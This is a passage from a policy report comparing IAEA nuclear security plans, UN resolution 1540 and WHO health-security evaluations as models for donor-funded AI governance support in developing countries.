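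At the end of 2024, 93 states had approved plans, up from about 85 in 2019, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). States had yet to accept another 17 plans. A government may hesitate because acceptance commits several ministries, some of which may not have budgeted for the work.

Keeping the plans up to date on the official four-year cycle has proved difficult. Sixteen states updated theirs in 2024, about as many as in each of the two years before. At that rate, updating all 93 would take nearly six years. Some reviews may find nothing to change, but the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists only 15 review missions in the year to June 2025, while a four-year cycle would need about 23 a year.

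### What donors can see, and what stays secret

Egypt used its nuclear security plan to divide work among donors. The IAEA helped the regulator with its rules, while the United States, Britain and Canada trained the operators of nuclear facilities. Romania invited Norway's radiation protection authority to the meeting that finalised its plan, because Norway was already paying for a related project. Tajikistan combined its nuclear security plan, its work on resolution 1540 and a European Union plan in one national document. All three examples come from the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plans*. The IAEA has an interest in presenting the plans well, but the examples are specific enough to copy.

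A list of a country's security needs would also show thieves where its security is weak, so the IAEA publishes the number of plans and names the countries it visits but keeps sensitive details confidential. A donor can't look up a country's weaknesses as it can look up cyber projects on the Cybil portal, so the government or the IAEA has to tell the donor what is needed. This works when an official makes the effort, as in Egypt. In July 2025, 19 years after the first plan, the IAEA was still developing a voluntary way to match requests with offers across countries.

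Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge results, but some can be counted. Lebanon sent 42 disused radioactive sources, mostly from medical facilities, to safe storage abroad, and the head of its atomic energy commission credited cooperation through the plan. Those sources can no longer be stolen in Lebanon, which is a more convincing result than the IAEA's course ratings. Participants rated its 2024 training 4.74 out of 5 on average, after 4.75 in 2022 and 4.76 in 2023. Scores that high and steady can't show which courses need improvement. The IAEA has begun to test trainees before and after selected courses, and it asks participants six months later whether they have used what they learned.

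Much of the money comes from the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which had €28 million to allot in 2024. Donors that year included 21 governments, the EU and 16 non-governmental contributors. China, Pakistan and the United States all contributed, which shows that rivals can support the same fund when each fears the same accident or theft. States that receive help through a plan do not have to contribute.

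Split equally, €28 million would give each of the 93 states with approved plans about €300,000, and the fund also pays for other work. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), delivered at an IAEA meeting in March, warned of a "significant funding shortfall" in some parts of the programme and asked other donors to give more. A good plan therefore helps donors see what to fund but does not guarantee that they will fund it.

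### How WHO's evaluations score a country

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states and territories. They require countries to build the capacity to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency. At first, countries reported on their own progress, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 showed that good self-reported results could be a poor guide to actual capacity. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review in which foreign experts check a country's own assessment.

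WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* covers 19 technical areas and ends with priority actions for each. National officials first score their country, and an external team then spends about a week questioning them and visiting sites. The two sides agree on a final score from 1 to 5 for each indicator.

| Score | Meaning | Invented example: testing for a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity | Samples go abroad, with no agreement in place |
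| 2 | Limited capacity | One laboratory can test, but often lacks supplies |
| 3 | Developed capacity | The laboratory tests reliably in the capital |
| 4 | Demonstrated capacity | Samples arrive from every region and results come back in time |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity | The national budget pays, and the laboratory helps its neighbours |

About 100 countries had completed an evaluation by mid-2019, and many have since had a second. Eritrea, Laos and Zimbabwe, for example, had theirs in 2025, seven to nine years after the first. Evaluations that far apart can't guide a yearly budget, but most countries outside Latin America have had less follow-up from the cyber maturity reviews. WHO also publishes the reports, so donors can read the same list of weaknesses as the health minister.

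After an evaluation, the country is supposed to write a National Action Plan for Health Security that gives the cost of each activity. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, created by WHO and the World Bank, reported that 59 countries had completed a plan and that none had full funding. It is unclear how many of these plans had reliable cost estimates, which donors generally need before they can fund a plan.

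A dedicated fund, the Pandemic Fund hosted by the World Bank, was created only after COVID-19. In its first round in 2023, it awarded $338 million for projects in 37 countries, while applicants had requested more than $2.5 billion. They could base their proposals on existing evaluations and plans, but countries had waited years for that earlier work to lead to funding.

### Did the scores predict performance in the pandemic?

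Early evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic cast doubt on the scores. Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that neither the evaluation scores nor the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by American researchers and the Economist's research arm, correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. The United States ranked first in the index and later lost more than a million people to the disease.

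A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 compared infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. Preparedness scores, including those from WHO's evaluations, had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with lower infection rates. This suggests that laboratories and emergency plans achieve less if people ignore health advice.

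Defenders of the Global Health Security Index scores have two good replies. A country with more laboratories finds more cases and records more deaths, so it can look worse than a country that barely tests. Rich countries also tend to have both high scores and many old people, who were much more likely to die. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age, estimated the deaths missing from official counts, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths than their age structure would predict.

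That result weakens the claim that preparedness made no difference, but it doesn't support WHO's scores because it concerns the other index. Comparisons are also difficult because several large European countries had no WHO evaluation before the pandemic. The scores are best read as a list of what a country lacks, and they are poor forecasts because they can't measure whether a president will listen to the health ministry.

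An AI safety score would probably have the same weakness. A ministry could have excellent testers and still release a dangerous chatbot because the minister had promised it before an election.

### What a binding obligation adds

| | Resolution 1540 | Nuclear security plans | WHO evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Binding on all UN members | Voluntary plan based on agreed guidance, alongside treaties for states that join them | Binding duty to build capacity, voluntary evaluation |
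| Confidentiality | Summaries of requests are public | Sensitive details stay confidential | Scores and reports are public |
| Money | Volunteers, with little money for the committee itself | A pooled fund and direct help from donors | National budgets and donors, with a dedicated fund since 2022 |
| Follow-up | Reports when states choose to send them | Review every three to four years, often later in practice | New evaluation, sometimes after seven years or more |

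The argument for obligation is that it gives officials grounds to demand resources from their own government. A head of customs who wants detectors can tell the finance minister that the Security Council requires them. The obligation also remains when the minister leaves office, and donors have less reason to worry that they are imposing their own priorities.

The record of resolution 1540 suggests that an obligation alone mainly leads states to pass laws and file reports. Nearly every state has reported, but the 24 with requests for assistance are few compared with the many that have unmet duties. The nuclear plans created no new duty, but they gave a country an agreed list of needs, specialists to call and some money, which together seem to matter more than an obligation.

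The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear security also has a binding treaty on protecting material, whose stricter 2005 amendment had 137 parties by the end of 2024. Rich countries have an obvious interest in preventing nuclear theft anywhere, but few of their voters will worry about an AI system giving bad medical advice in Luo. A voluntary AI plan might therefore attract less money than a nuclear one, even if it were just as well designed.

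A binding Security Council resolution on AI also looks unlikely. Both China and the United States can veto one, and the United States has told the Council that it rejects central control of AI by international bodies. Even if one passed, a broad duty to test AI systems would be hardest to meet for states that have no one to do the testing.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the International Health Regulations put most of the work on the country where the danger might arise. A narrower duty would be fairer. For break-ins by AI agents, the most useful duty would require the developer's home government to ensure that the company notifies any state whose systems its agent has entered. Kenya can't impose that rule on developers in California or Shanghai, so it needs the countries where developers are based to agree to it.

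### What AI assistance can't simply copy

External scores depend on an agreed standard. If one reviewer gives Kenya a 3 because it has a testing team, and another gives Jamaica a 3 because it has a strategy, a donor learns nothing by comparing them. Similarly, a committee cannot tabulate obligations until they exist. For now, reviewers could rate countries only against a donor's own list, which would strengthen the suspicion that donors decide what countries lack.

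The standard could be guidance rather than a treaty. The IAEA bases its plans on guidance that officials from member states negotiate, and 71 states now sit on the committee that supervises it. The network of AI safety institutes has begun to publish best practices for testing, which could become one chapter of similar guidance for AI. The network would first have to let many more developing countries help draft the guidance, and add chapters on incident response and on the legal power to delay an unsafe product.

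### One country plan that all donors use

A government could begin a shared country plan by listing what it needs to be able to do about AI. Each donor would then agree to pay for items on the list instead of commissioning its own assessment. Tajikistan's single plan shows that a government can combine the demands of several international bodies, even when some are legally binding and others are voluntary. An AI plan could take its facts from the UNESCO and UNDP assessments that many countries already have.

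The public part of a plan might look like this invented example.

| Need | Institution in charge | Who pays | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test health chatbots in two national languages | Standards bureau | Donor A | 2030 |
| Keep access records for the health portal for a year | Health ministry | National budget | Permanent |
| Find an emergency contact at each major AI developer | Incident response team | Existing staff | 2027 |
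| Give a regulator the power to delay an unsafe system | Technology ministry | Nobody yet | 2028 |

The last line would be the most useful to a donor with money left, because it is small, someone is responsible for it, and the tests in the first line could not stop anything without it. A clearing house could send that line to possible funders almost word for word.

Governments could adopt a milder form of the nuclear rule on secrecy. They would publish the needs, funders and dates, but keep details that help attackers, such as the wording that gets around a chatbot's safeguards in Zulu, in a confidential annex. Officials should not use the annex to hide a bad result about a product on sale, because warning patients matters more than protecting the supplier.

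The final meeting should include every donor active in the field, as Romania's included Norway. The government should chair it, because funders can easily turn a national plan into their own. UNESCO, UNDP or the proposed UN funders' platform could provide the secretary, but if the plan belonged to one agency, the others would have an excuse to write their own.

This would need few coordinators. According to the IAEA's brochure, six officers worked directly with states on 114 plans, approved or in preparation. At the same ratio, five people could serve the 92 vulnerable states on the UN's list. If each cost $150,000 a year including travel, the total would be $750,000. The $150,000 is a guess, somewhat generous for salaries but probably not for flights. The real cost would be higher, because the IAEA's officers can also call on the agency's technical staff, and there is no comparable pool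 of experts for AI.

A lending pool also needs no treaty. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA lent 428 pieces of equipment, such as handheld radiation detectors, to five states from a stock of more than 1,590. Few ministries need a large AI testing set-up all year. A regional centre could lend a ministry access to paid models, computing time and trained graders for the six weeks before a chatbot launch, then lend them to the next country.

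Reviews should be more frequent than in nuclear security, because a supplier can change a chatbot overnight, while a radioactive source behaves the same way for years. A four-year-old list of systems to test would be of little use. The ministry could update the list every six months, while institutions and laws could still be reviewed on the longer cycle. For a country such as Jamaica, which already has a UNESCO assessment, the first version could be two pages long and ready before the next donor mission.
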